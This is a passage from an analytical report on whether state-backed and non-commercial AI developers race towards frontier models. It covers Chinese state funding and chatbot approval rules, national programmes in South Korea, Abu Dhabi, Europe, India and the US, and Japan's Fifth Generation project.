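State investors have since backed companies closer to the frontier. Lazarus (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* that they took part in more than 140 AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than 10 a year before 2018. She lists Moonshot's $700 million round of January 2026 among the large deals that state-backed money supported. The full $700 million would pay for more than 100 of the training runs in the voucher example.

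State money can also hurry a company, much as private money does. National guidance funds are supposed to wait 15 to 20 years for results, but they often invest through regional funds, which in turn invest through private venture capitalists. Wang reports that by the time the money reaches a company, its investors may want returns within three to five years. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals let investors demand their money back with interest if the company misses a target, such as a date for listing its shares. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is personally liable.

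A founder in that position has a strong reason to rush towards revenue or a stock listing, even if most of the money came from taxpayers. But reaching those goals may not require a more capable model.

### State laboratories

China also has laboratories that the state set up itself. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit institute founded in 2018 with government support, announced Wu Dao 2.0 in June 2021, well before ChatGPT. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 and slightly more than Google's largest model. The comparison with GPT-3 overstates Wu Dao's advantage, because Wu Dao used only some of its parameters for each piece of text while GPT-3 used all of them.

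The academy has no shareholders, yet it was evidently willing to compete to build the largest model. Whether it was racing in the stricter sense is less clear, because we can't tell from the model's size whether the academy changed its plans or dropped any tests in response to OpenAI or Google.

Other state laboratories do more to support the field. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a leader in advanced AI development and increasingly in AI governance, according to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which gets provincial and city money, builds computing platforms and infrastructure with both civilian and military uses. Kyle Chan writes in his newsletter High Capacity that state-backed laboratories also train researchers and help set industry standards. A laboratory can speed up frontier model building without trying to be first itself, by training people who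 later join Alibaba or DeepSeek.

Zhipu shows how hard it can be to separate public from private development. It grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University, a state university in Beijing, and some of the group's researchers had worked on Wu Dao. Alibaba and several city governments invested in it. In March 2025 alone, state-owned investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu announced investments in the company, although it is based in Beijing. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

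Zhipu's chief executive says its mission is to achieve AGI. But private investors have backed the company alongside a public university and city governments, so its ambition is poor evidence of how a developer behaves without a profit motive.

### Idle chips and official warnings

Much of the computing power that local governments wanted has few users. *地方政府布局AI应避免“重投资、轻消费”* (盛, 汪 and 龙, August 2026) cites an industry estimate that China's AI computing centres use only 30% of their capacity on average. One centre in a western city, with about 1,000 chips, used less than 30% of its capacity and cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. Governments and their financing companies make up only about 35% of the investors in such centres, so private investors overbuilt too.

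Chinese news outlets had earlier reported that up to 80% of new computing capacity was unused, a more dramatic figure relayed by MIT Technology Review and AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). That figure may have described the worst moment after the building boom.

Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, told an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that the hundred model war had caused "a huge waste of resources, especially computing power". Baidu had its own model and stood to gain if others dropped out, but most developers later retreated, which suggests he was right.

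China's leaders have complained as well. In July 2025 President Xi Jinping asked about AI, computing power and electric vehicles, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" In January 2026 the central government issued rules that list what guidance funds may and may not invest in and require formal reviews of their results. The national planning agency has warned repeatedly since August 2025 against rushing blindly into new industries, most recently robots, according to 京报网's *防止盲目跟风”，听懂国家发改委的屡屡提醒* (2026).

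Data centre construction has continued despite the warnings. Chen (2026) reported in *Backlash vs boom* that in July 2026 towns and counties were competing for data centres and winning some from major cities. On 27 November, Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* described a new warning in an official Communist Party publication about data centres without enough demand. In *China's AI reality goes beyond market volatility* (2026), published the same day, the state news agency Xinhua rejected talk of a bubble and argued that technical progress and usefulness matter more than investors' returns.

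Some of the waste may turn out to be useful. Sixth Tone compares the empty data centres to the fibre-optic cables that American companies laid in the 1990s, most of which sat unused for years before they carried the modern internet. The comparison is weak for chips, which Sheng and colleagues expect to lose their value in three to five years. Wang's comparison with electric cars is stronger. About 400 of China's 500 new electric-car ventures closed, but the price war left the survivors very competitive abroad. The hundred-model war similarly cut the price of using Chinese models by more than 90%.

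### What were they racing for?

Cities clearly race each other in what resembles a multipolar trap. They raise their subsidies because another city might attract the company first. Chinese officials can't keep any profit from this, but they can gain a promotion. That incentive weakens one possible defense of the anti-capitalist account, which is that officials gain little from a building boom.

However, that race is to build a local industry. Copying an existing model or building a data centre that sits empty does little to bring AGI closer, so this is only weak evidence that non-commercial developers would race dangerously at the frontier.

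The central government is more likely to be racing, but the evidence is weak. It announced the national AI fund days after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports, and Wang sees American pressure as a reason for the extra spending. But officials probably took longer than a few days to plan a fund of that size, and even without a race, China would need its own chips to have a reliable supply. The national AI plan of August 2025 doesn't mention America or competition. Its main targets are for the use of AI, which is meant to reach 70% in six key areas by 2027. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise finds that Chinese developers are racing toward goals other than building the most advanced models, partly because of government priorities.

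The developers closest to the frontier were mostly private. MERICS argues that companies that take off with little state support, such as DeepSeek, are often the most disruptive, and that attempts to steer AI firms towards national aims rarely work. DiPippo and colleagues report that Beijing deliberately leaves fast-moving fields like AI to private firms and steers those firms with incentives and political oversight. In *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, Osawa reports that large private companies from other industries have also started building models from scratch to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

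The government still helped these companies. In *China's evolving industrial policy for AI*, Chan, Smith and colleagues expect state support for research, talent and cheap computing to speed up China's progress. But Alibaba and ByteDance could pay for their models from their large businesses, and DeepSeek had money from a hedge fund, so all three would probably have built their models without government subsidies.

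## Does Chinese government approval slow down releases?

The Chinese government subsidises AI developers, but it also decides when they may open a chatbot to the public. Waiting for approval has delayed some launches by months. It has probably slowed the development of new models much less, because a company can keep training while it waits.

### How a company gets approval

The main rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as a popular chatbot could, its developer has to go through these steps:

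1. The company tests its model and checks its training data. This is the security assessment.
2. It files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.
3. It files the service itself through the regulator's provincial office. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this combination "dual filing".
4. Officials put their own questions to the model. These include questions about political topics and President Xi Jinping, according to Euronews (2024).
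5. Once the service is live, the company must display the model's name and filing number.

A company can fail the filing process, so it involves more than sending in a form. NBC Chicago, relaying a Financial Times report, describes a company in Hangzhou whose model failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed the second after months of "guessing and adjusting". Regulators can also order a company to suspend its service if it breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem.

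Developers who build an app on an already approved model only have to register with the regulator's local office. A start-up can therefore build a homework helper on Alibaba's approved model without filing a model of its own.

### What the tests measure

A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), gives the details. The current version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", from calls to overthrow the socialist system to pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two concern wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

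The company needs three banks of test questions and has to update them at least once a month:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample used | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers show none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

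A model can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000, before any filter the company adds, and still pass the first test. But a model can't pass by refusing every awkward question, because the third bank has to include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A chatbot might have to explain how China's legislature works but refuse to help write a call to abolish it. The Hangzhou company may have spent its months of guessing on distinctions like this.

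The results are easy to see in approved chatbots. Hong Kong Free Press' *Talk about something else* (2023) reports that Baidu's Ernie Bot gave the news agency AFP state-approved answers to some taboo questions and no answer to others. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* found that none of three leading Chinese chatbots would give any information about Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize.

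None of the 31 risks involves a model helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer, or escaping human control. The requirements also don't become stricter as a model gets larger or more capable. They mainly control what chatbots tell the public, especially about politics, so a developer could pass every test with a model that is dangerous in other ways.

It is also unclear how strictly officials apply the standard. Editors who worked on its English translation at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the tougher measures can be enforced when Chinese developers compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. Under the standard, companies should repeat the safety assessment after an important update, but they can do it in-house. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba helped draft the standard.

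### More than 1,200 approved services

The regulator has approved more services every year. The figures below come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Period | Newly approved services | Total at the end | Average per month |
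|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, from 31 August | 64 | 64 | 16 |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 | 20 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 37 |
| 2026, to 31 October | 497 | 1,245 | 50 |

Another 955 apps had gone through the lighter registration by the end of October 2026. In September and October, local offices registered 224 apps, and 133 services completed the full filing.

These numbers rule out a general freeze on launches, but they don't show how long a typical company waits. Approvals could rise because officials work faster or because more companies apply. The regulator's notice doesn't include how many applicants failed or when each successful one applied.

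### Ernie Bot's 168 days

Baidu's wait is the best documented. It unveiled Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, 168 days later. The Malaysian Insight's *China's Baidu rolls out ChatGPT rival to public* (2023) calls Ernie Bot the first Chinese AI app fully available to the public.

The rules took effect only on day 152 of the 168, so for most of that time Baidu was waiting for the government to decide what approval would require. The last 16 days are a poor measure of how long an ordinary application takes, because Baidu had probably been talking to officials for months. The government delayed Ernie Bot by at most 168 days, and perhaps by much less, since Baidu ran invitation-only tests from March and might have done so for a while anyway.

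Baidu kept developing its model in the meantime. By August it had moved Ernie Bot to a newer model, Ernie 3.5, and added plugins for tasks such as summarising long texts and analysing data (Li, 2023). Its chief executive, Robin Li, said that "to stay ahead of the game, we keep upgrading our models" (Baidu, 2023). Baidu's cloud customers were already using Ernie 3.5, but the company lacked a mass audience, whose questions might have helped it find the model's faults sooner.

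Waiting also hurt Baidu less than it would have hurt a developer in an open market. ByteDance, Zhipu, MiniMax and several others opened their models to the public on 31 August too, according to *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models* (Fan, 2023). None of them had been able to take Baidu's customers while it waited. OpenAI couldn't easily do so either, because China bans ChatGPT, as DW notes. Two research institutes, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also opened their models that day, so non-commercial developers needed approval as well.

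Apple's wait was much longer. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) reported in July 2026 that regulators had approved the company's AI features, with Baidu and Alibaba as its reported partners. *Tim Cook announces major Apple Intelligence update for China* (The News International, 2026) describes years of regulatory delay and reports that Cook, Apple's chairman, said in October that a test version would arrive later that month. But Apple is an American company that offered its AI through Chinese partners during a trade dispute, so its case is weak evidence of how long Alibaba or DeepSeek would wait. The Hangzhou company, which waited months, is a better comparison, but there are too few known cases to estimate a typical wait.

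### What companies can do without approval

The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A developer can therefore train a model of any size, let its engineers use it, and start on a successor before officials test the first one. This exemption could become more important if AI takes over more of the research, as Liang Wenfeng hopes it will at DeepSeek.

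Some of the rules do affect training if the company later wants to offer the model to the public. The company must check each source of training data before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. It must also filter the data before training. These steps take time and staff, and may remove some useful text. But they don't limit how much compute a developer uses or how soon it starts the next training run.

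### Huawei chips and surrendered passports

Officials may have slowed DeepSeek's research more by influencing its choice of chips. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, officials encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, according to three unnamed sources cited by the Financial Times. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on the Ascend chips. It couldn't complete a successful run even with Huawei's engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model. *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025) reports that these problems were the main reason R2 missed a planned launch in May.

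If the sources are right, this delayed both the model and its launch. But the officials wanted to make China less dependent on American chips, not to slow AI down, and less dependence could help Chinese developers go faster later. Liang may not have needed much persuading, since he reportedly wants to support Chinese chipmakers anyway.

The government also restricted some researchers' contact with outsiders. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes reports that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports because they knew things that could count as state secrets. Officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The provincial government was screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders, and had told headhunters to stop recruiting the company's staff.

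Keeping researchers at home probably slows their work a little, because they learn less from foreign colleagues. Keeping headhunters away could speed work up, since DeepSeek would lose fewer people to competitors. The secrecy looks meant more to protect a lead than to slow anyone down. The screening of investors didn't stop DeepSeek's fundraising in 2026.

### A law for the whole life cycle

China still has no single national law on AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the national planning agency, said the government would speed up work on one and set safety standards and ethical rules for AI systems at every stage from research to use. 每经网's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026) reports that developers would have to do more to manage risks, disclose them promptly, and report safety incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities.

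Standards for the whole life cycle could apply to models still in the laboratory, which the filing system doesn't cover. But Wang didn't announce any limits on training, and he promised transition periods, regular reviews to remove outdated rules, and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test products under supervision with more room for mistakes. The government hasn't published the text of the law, so it isn't yet clear whether it will slow development.

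### When the government chooses to wait

The Carnegie Endowment's study argues that China's leaders tighten control of AI when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT showed how far behind Chinese developers were, the regulator proposed that all training data and all model answers be true and accurate, which no developer could have achieved. Chinese scholars objected publicly, and Baidu lobbied quietly against the proposal. The final rules, published in July, only require developers to take effective measures to make their data and answers more accurate. China also put off its plans for a national AI law.

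Fear of falling behind the United States is a plausible reason for this retreat, but China's economy was also weak. Growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment exceeded 20% by June 2023. The government might have been lenient with a promising industry even if OpenAI had never existed. The years since DeepSeek's success don't fully fit the pattern either, because China has added rules, such as compulsory labels on AI-generated content, but has also approved services faster than ever. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the faster approvals to the government's growing confidence that it can control chatbots' output.

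The events of 2023 still weaken the idea that nobody can escape a multipolar trap. A developer that delays a release alone can lose customers to its rivals, but the Chinese government made all its developers wait together. It did so mainly to control political speech, and it let them keep training models. It could use the same power to slow the development of dangerous models, but American developers might then pull further ahead.

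## Are governments' national AI models built to win a race?

A few national AI models are built to win a race, but most governments outside China aim for something cheaper than a frontier model. They usually want a model that handles their own languages, complies with their laws, or keeps working if a foreign supplier cuts them off. South Korea started with that kind of aim and has since moved close to racing.

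The last column of this table covers only two of the four signs of racing: naming a rival, and changing spending or timing because of it. There is no good public evidence that any of these programmes cut safety work to keep up, or that their leaders continued development while calling for a slower pace.

| Programme | Main aim | Public money | Compute | Signs of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, Abu Dhabi (2023) | A leading open-weight model | Not published | Up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips | Named rivals in its advertising |
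| OpenEuroLLM, European Union (2025) | Open, lawful models for Europe's languages | About €37 million in total, over half from an EU programme | Public supercomputers | None clear |
| Apertus, Switzerland (2025) | An open, lawful model for many languages | Paid through public universities | Up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips | None clear |
| SEA-LION, Singapore (2023) | Models for Southeast Asian languages | S$70 million (about $52 million) | Modest, since it mostly adapts existing models | None clear |
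| IndiaAI Mission (2024) | Indian models and cheap compute | About $1.2 billion over five years, for all its work | 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for one start-up | Announced its model plan just after DeepSeek's success |
| South Korea's model contest (2025) | A home-grown model close to the world's best | 530 billion won ($390 million) pledged | About 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips per team by late 2026 | Set its target by its rivals' performance |
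| South Korea's frontier project (from 2027) | A model to match China's best open ones | About 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) | 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips | Both |
| Genesis Mission, United States (2025) | Faster scientific research | No fixed sum in the founding order | Supercomputers at national laboratories | Spoke of a race, but named no rival model |

### Falcon's months at the top

Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, released Falcon 40B in May 2023. It advertised the model as the best in the world because it led Hugging Face's ranking of open models. In September the institute released the much larger Falcon 180B, which also topped the ranking, just ahead of Meta's Llama 2. Almazrouei and colleagues, who built the models, report in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) that they trained the first on 384 chips and the second on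 as many as 4,096.

There is no public evidence that the institute made Falcon larger, or released it sooner, because of what Meta was doing. The institute clearly wanted people to know that it had beaten Meta, but a laboratory can build a model for reasons unrelated to its rivals and then advertise whichever comparison makes it look best.

The institute's later releases don't look like the work of a developer determined to stay in front. Falcon 3, released in December 2024, had at most 10 billion parameters, and Falcon-H1, released in May 2025, had at most 34 billion. The institute promoted both as strong for their size, and neither was near the frontier. Abu Dhabi could have afforded larger models. Instead, one of its state-backed funds, MGX, bought a stake in OpenAI, which lets it gain from the race at less expense than trying to win.

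### Models for languages and laws

OpenEuroLLM, a group of about 20 European universities, companies and computing centres, is building open models that cover all the EU's official languages and comply with its AI law. Switzerland's two federal technology universities and its national supercomputing centre released the Apertus models in September 2025 with similar aims, and published the training data and code as well as the weights.

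The Apertus team also left out material from websites whose owners had objected to AI training, even if it had been copied before they objected. This showed restraint, because more data usually makes a better model and a racing developer would want to keep the material.

Singapore's SEA-LION models are designed for languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, which large American models used to handle poorly. Their developers trained the first versions from scratch, but in late 2025 they built one on Alibaba's Qwen. They wouldn't have done that if their main aim had been to beat Alibaba or to be independent of it.

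India is harder to classify. Its government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, mainly to give researchers and start-ups cheap access to chips. In January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that India would build its own large model, citing DeepSeek's low costs as encouragement. The timing suggests a reaction to DeepSeek, although DeepSeek had just shown that such a model was affordable. The first company chosen, Sarvam AI, has concentrated on Indian languages and speech.

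### South Korea's knock-out contest

South Korea's science ministry deliberately set developers against each other. Its contest, launched in June 2025, works like this:

1. Fifteen groups applied, and in August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage.
2. The state supplies the teams with chips, training data and money for hiring researchers from abroad.
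3. About every six months, each team submits a model. Benchmarks count for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25.
4. The ministry eliminates the weakest and spends more on the others, until two remain.

TechCrunch's *How South Korea plans to best OpenAI Google others with homegrown AI* reports that the government pledged 530 billion won, with a target of at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

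The first round ended in January 2026 with two eliminations instead of one. LG came first with 90.2 points out of 100, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). NC AI came last, and the ministry also disqualified Naver because the parts of its model that process images and sound used weights from Alibaba's Qwen instead of weights Naver had trained from scratch. Kan, Wang and Patel argue in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (2026) that the disqualification was harsh because the ministry had not made the rule clear until the teams had submitted their models.

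The next controversy was over Motif Technologies, the start-up that took the empty place. It had fewer than 30 staff, yet its model scored 47 on a widely used index of AI performance, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The ministry still eliminated it in August. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung praised Motif's technology but said its model had done less well on usability (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores, but it was not reinstated.

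Kan and colleagues find the decision baffling. They point out that users knew whose model they were testing, and that experts graded vague qualities such as "ecosystem impact", which probably favoured large companies. They may be right, but a government that cared only about having the most capable model would have kept Motif, so the result also suggests that the ministry wanted a model that Korean businesses and offices would use.

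The third round is under way, and the ministry expects to name the two finalists in February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

### A bigger budget after Mythos

By then the contest may matter much less. In October 2026 Ryu announced a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won of public investment, about nine times the original pledge for the contest. He said the government and Korean companies agreed that global competition had entered a completely different phase since Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April (Nam, 2026). On 2 December parliament passed the 2027 budget, which includes about 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and people to build a top-level model (김, 2026).

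The government changed its spending because of a rival's model and said so, which is about the clearest case of the second sign in any state programme outside China. Ryu also told reporters that competing on equal terms with American companies was unrealistic, but that South Korea could aim for a model comparable to China's best open ones (안, 2026).

The independent lawmaker Han Dong-hoon disputed the ministry's explanation. He said that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the contest began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy" (Nam, 2026). If he is right, Mythos was partly an excuse to replace a bad plan. Ryu partly agrees about the plan, saying that the companies themselves had told the ministry to stop dividing its chips among competitors and pool them.

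South Korea's case also involves profit. LG, SK Telecom and the start-ups all have shareholders, so only the ministry's conduct, not the companies' eagerness to win, is evidence about non-commercial developers. In the frontier project, companies must match the public money with private funds, and the state will hold shares so that the public can benefit from any returns. Officials can't keep those returns, and they gave national security and the gap with foreign models as their reasons, although someone who blames capitalism could still say that the ministry is behaving like an investor.

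### When insurance turns into a race

South Korea had another reason to spend more. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for every customer, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. The ban was temporary, but a ministry official in Seoul said that people who had doubted the need for a Korean model had become more positive, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Sovereign AI' Gains Momentum Amid U.S. Export Controls*.

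A government can pay for a national AI model to avoid depending on foreign companies without competing to be first. Suppose it wants a model that can run its tax office if foreign companies withdraw theirs. Once it has one, it doesn't need to respond when a better model is released abroad, because the tax office still works. A government that wanted to be first would have to respond each time.

The difference disappears if the government defines "good enough" by what its rivals have. South Korea did this by setting a target of 95% of the best foreign model's performance. If that model scores 60 on a test, the Korean one needs 57, and if the foreign score rises to 80, the Korean one needs 76. The ministry wanted a Korean model as insurance, but its target rose whenever Anthropic or OpenAI released a better model. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, made a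 similar complaint to Lee, saying that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

A government that wants its own AI only as insurance can still speed up other developers by buying chips. In 2025 South Korea set aside about 1.46 trillion won for 13,000 processors, partly to rely less on foreign computing (OECD). Because chips are scarce, such purchases could slightly slow the leading laboratories in the short run. But they also give Nvidia more money and more reason to expand. Kan and colleagues argue that Nvidia promotes national AI because it doesn't want to depend on a few very large customers. They also expect much of the capacity in South Korea's planned data centres to go to Anthropic or OpenAI, which would help the companies South Korea fears depending on.

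Governments also copy each other. In February 2025, weeks after the United States unveiled Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project, South Korea announced a plan to buy chips, and Fortune (2025) described AI competition as becoming a contest among nations. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, now runs a knock-out contest with €125 million for ten teams, at most six of which will pass the first review. Johannes Otterbach, who helped start it, wrote that Europe's three AI start-ups with billion-dollar valuations "aren't enough to win" and that Europe needs thirty. Still, the German contest is less likely to produce copies of American models, because entrants had to propose a roughly tenfold improvement in something like energy use or the amount of data needed.

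### Restrained or merely poor?

The European projects could not race at the frontier on their present budgets. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. On that trend, the largest run of 2026 would cost more than $400 million, excluding salaries and most failed experiments. OpenEuroLLM's whole budget is about a tenth of that and must last several years, although the project also gets computing time on public machines.

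South Korea's frontier project could afford such a run. With matching private money, it would have about $7 billion, close to what DeepSeek raised in its first round. But Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round, about nine times as much, which explains why Ryu ruled out competing with the Americans.

OpenEuroLLM has too little money to reach the frontier, but it could have put a small team to work on the strongest model it could afford. Instead, it chose to spread the work among 20 organisations and dozens of languages. Kan and colleagues estimate that Motif spent only about $15 million on compute for its model, including experiments, and they rank it as the best open model from outside China at the time. OpenEuroLLM had more than twice that amount to spend.

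The best test of whether a government wants to race is what it does when it has more money. South Korea raised its ambitions along with its budget, so it probably aimed lower before because it lacked funds. Abu Dhabi had plenty of money and moved to smaller models. The Swiss and OpenEuroLLM teams have not yet had several billion euros to spend, so we don't know whether they would stay out of the race if they did.

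### A Manhattan Project for science

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order describes America as in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and compares the mission's urgency to the Manhattan Project's. It gave the Department of Energy 270 days to demonstrate a first working version of a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models.

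The language fits the first sign, but the plan is mostly about using AI. The department wants to speed up research in fields such as fusion, materials and medicine, with help from the same companies that build frontier models. Getting a fusion result sooner does not bring AGI closer, though the mission could still contribute to the race indirectly by giving those companies valuable data and a government customer. The mission is weak evidence that the US government is racing to build the most capable model, since American companies were already doing that without it.

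### One laboratory for everyone

If national projects push each other to race, a single shared project might end the race. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that member states run one secure laboratory focused on safety, share the benefits, and ban all other development of advanced AI. The laboratory would have no competitors, so it could take as long as its tests required.

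This proposal depends mainly on its ban. An international laboratory operating alongside OpenAI, DeepSeek and other developers would be one more competitor, which usually adds danger in the race model. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a "CERN for AI" in 2025 partly to make Europe more competitive, and that laboratory could add danger in this way.

The main objection is that countries outside the laboratory would see it as a threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke hostile countermeasures, because rivals would expect the winner to dominate them. They were writing about one country's project, but China would have little reason to feel safer if the laboratory belonged to America and twenty allies. Letting China join would answer this objection, provided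 each side could check that the other had no secret laboratory.

Allies might hesitate too. The June order cut off South Korea, a close American ally, along with everyone else. A government that remembers this would probably want its own model as a backup unless the shared laboratory's host country had no power to lock it out.

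## Did Japan's Fifth Generation project start a race between states?

Governments were reacting to each other's AI plans long before South Korea held its contest. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented a plan to build computers that could reason. By the end of 1984 the United States, Britain and the European Community all had new computing programmes, which their supporters justified partly by pointing to Japan. So the Japanese project started a spending race, although the Americans who asked for the most money wanted it anyway and used Japan to argue for it.

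### Computers that reason

The Fifth Generation project began in 1982. Its name set it apart from four earlier generations of computers, built from vacuum tubes, then transistors, then increasingly dense chips. MITI expected future computers to spend most of their time drawing conclusions from stored knowledge, and wanted machines designed for that. It set up an institute in Tokyo, ICOT, to run the work. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes the institute's approach as a combination of logic programming and parallel processing.

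In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. This is a complete program:

```
from(radio, osaka).
japanese(X) :- from(X, osaka).
```

The first line states a fact, that the radio comes from Osaka. The second states a rule, that anything is Japanese if it comes from Osaka, with ":-" meaning "if". When someone asks whether the radio is Japanese, the computer finds the rule, looks for a fact showing that the radio comes from Osaka, finds it and answers yes. Engineers call each such step a logical inference.

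A useful program might have thousands of rules, and answering a single question could mean following many chains of them. Parallel processing helps because different processors can follow different chains at the same time. ICOT wanted about 1,000 processors to work together and make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second. Logic machines in 1983 made about 10,000 inferences a second.

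The project cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million (Ishikawa 1993, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*). Japanese computer companies lent ICOT its researchers, usually for about three years, and many more people worked on the project from inside the companies. In 1991 ICOT had 90 researchers and about 500 people under contract elsewhere (Uchida 1994, *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*).

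### Four replies in three years

| Programme | Start | Money | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982 | 54 billion yen ($417 million) over 11 years | MITI |
| MCC, United States | 1983 | $300 million over eight years | Member companies |
| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983 | $1 billion over ten years | Defense Department |
| Alvey, Britain | 1984 | About £350 million | Government and companies |
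| ESPRIT, European Community | 1984 | About 1.5 billion ECU in its first phase | Half the Community, half companies |

(The ECU was the unit of account that came before the euro.)

Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, was one of the first Americans to raise the alarm. He feared that Japanese companies would get American advances to market first. "I got on the horn and started screaming," he recalled, and he wrote to the presidents of American computer companies. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) credits him with helping to prompt a meeting in Orlando in early 1982, where 18 industry leaders agreed to do some of their research together.

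The result was the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which opened in September 1983 with 19 member companies. Each paid $150,000 to join, a fee that later rose to $1 million, and then chose which research to fund. The companies that funded a project had exclusive use of its patents for three years. MCC reacted to Japan about as directly as anyone did, but its members were ordinary companies protecting their sales, so its history isn't evidence of how developers behave without a profit motive.

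Japan had invited Britain to take part, and in October 1981 British academics, officials and business people attended the Tokyo conference where Japan presented its plans. Britain instead funded its own research through the Alvey programme. ESPRIT is a weaker example of a reaction to Japan, because European officials were also worried about American companies, which already sold a large share of Europe's computers.

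### How DARPA used Japan

The largest American reply came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for risky research that might help the armed forces. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, thought that tight budgets in the 1970s had starved the field. He took his idea for a big new programme to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its own. Over the next two years, the case for the programme changed from one draft to the next:

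1. In September 1982 Kahn asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years, and gave competition with Japan as the reason. He called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".
2. In May 1983 he asked for $689 million for the first phase of a ten-year programme. This time the rival was the Soviet Union.
3. In October 1983 DARPA published its official plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), which put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. The executive summary promises greater national security and economic strength, and names no rival country at all.

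If either of two very different countries could justify much the same programme, Kahn probably didn't want it mainly because of Japan.

Cooper wasn't much afraid of Japan either. He and Kahn went there to see the project and came back thinking that the Japanese were far behind the United States and had chosen the wrong technical path. But Cooper knew that members of Congress were worried. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted to Roland and Shiman.

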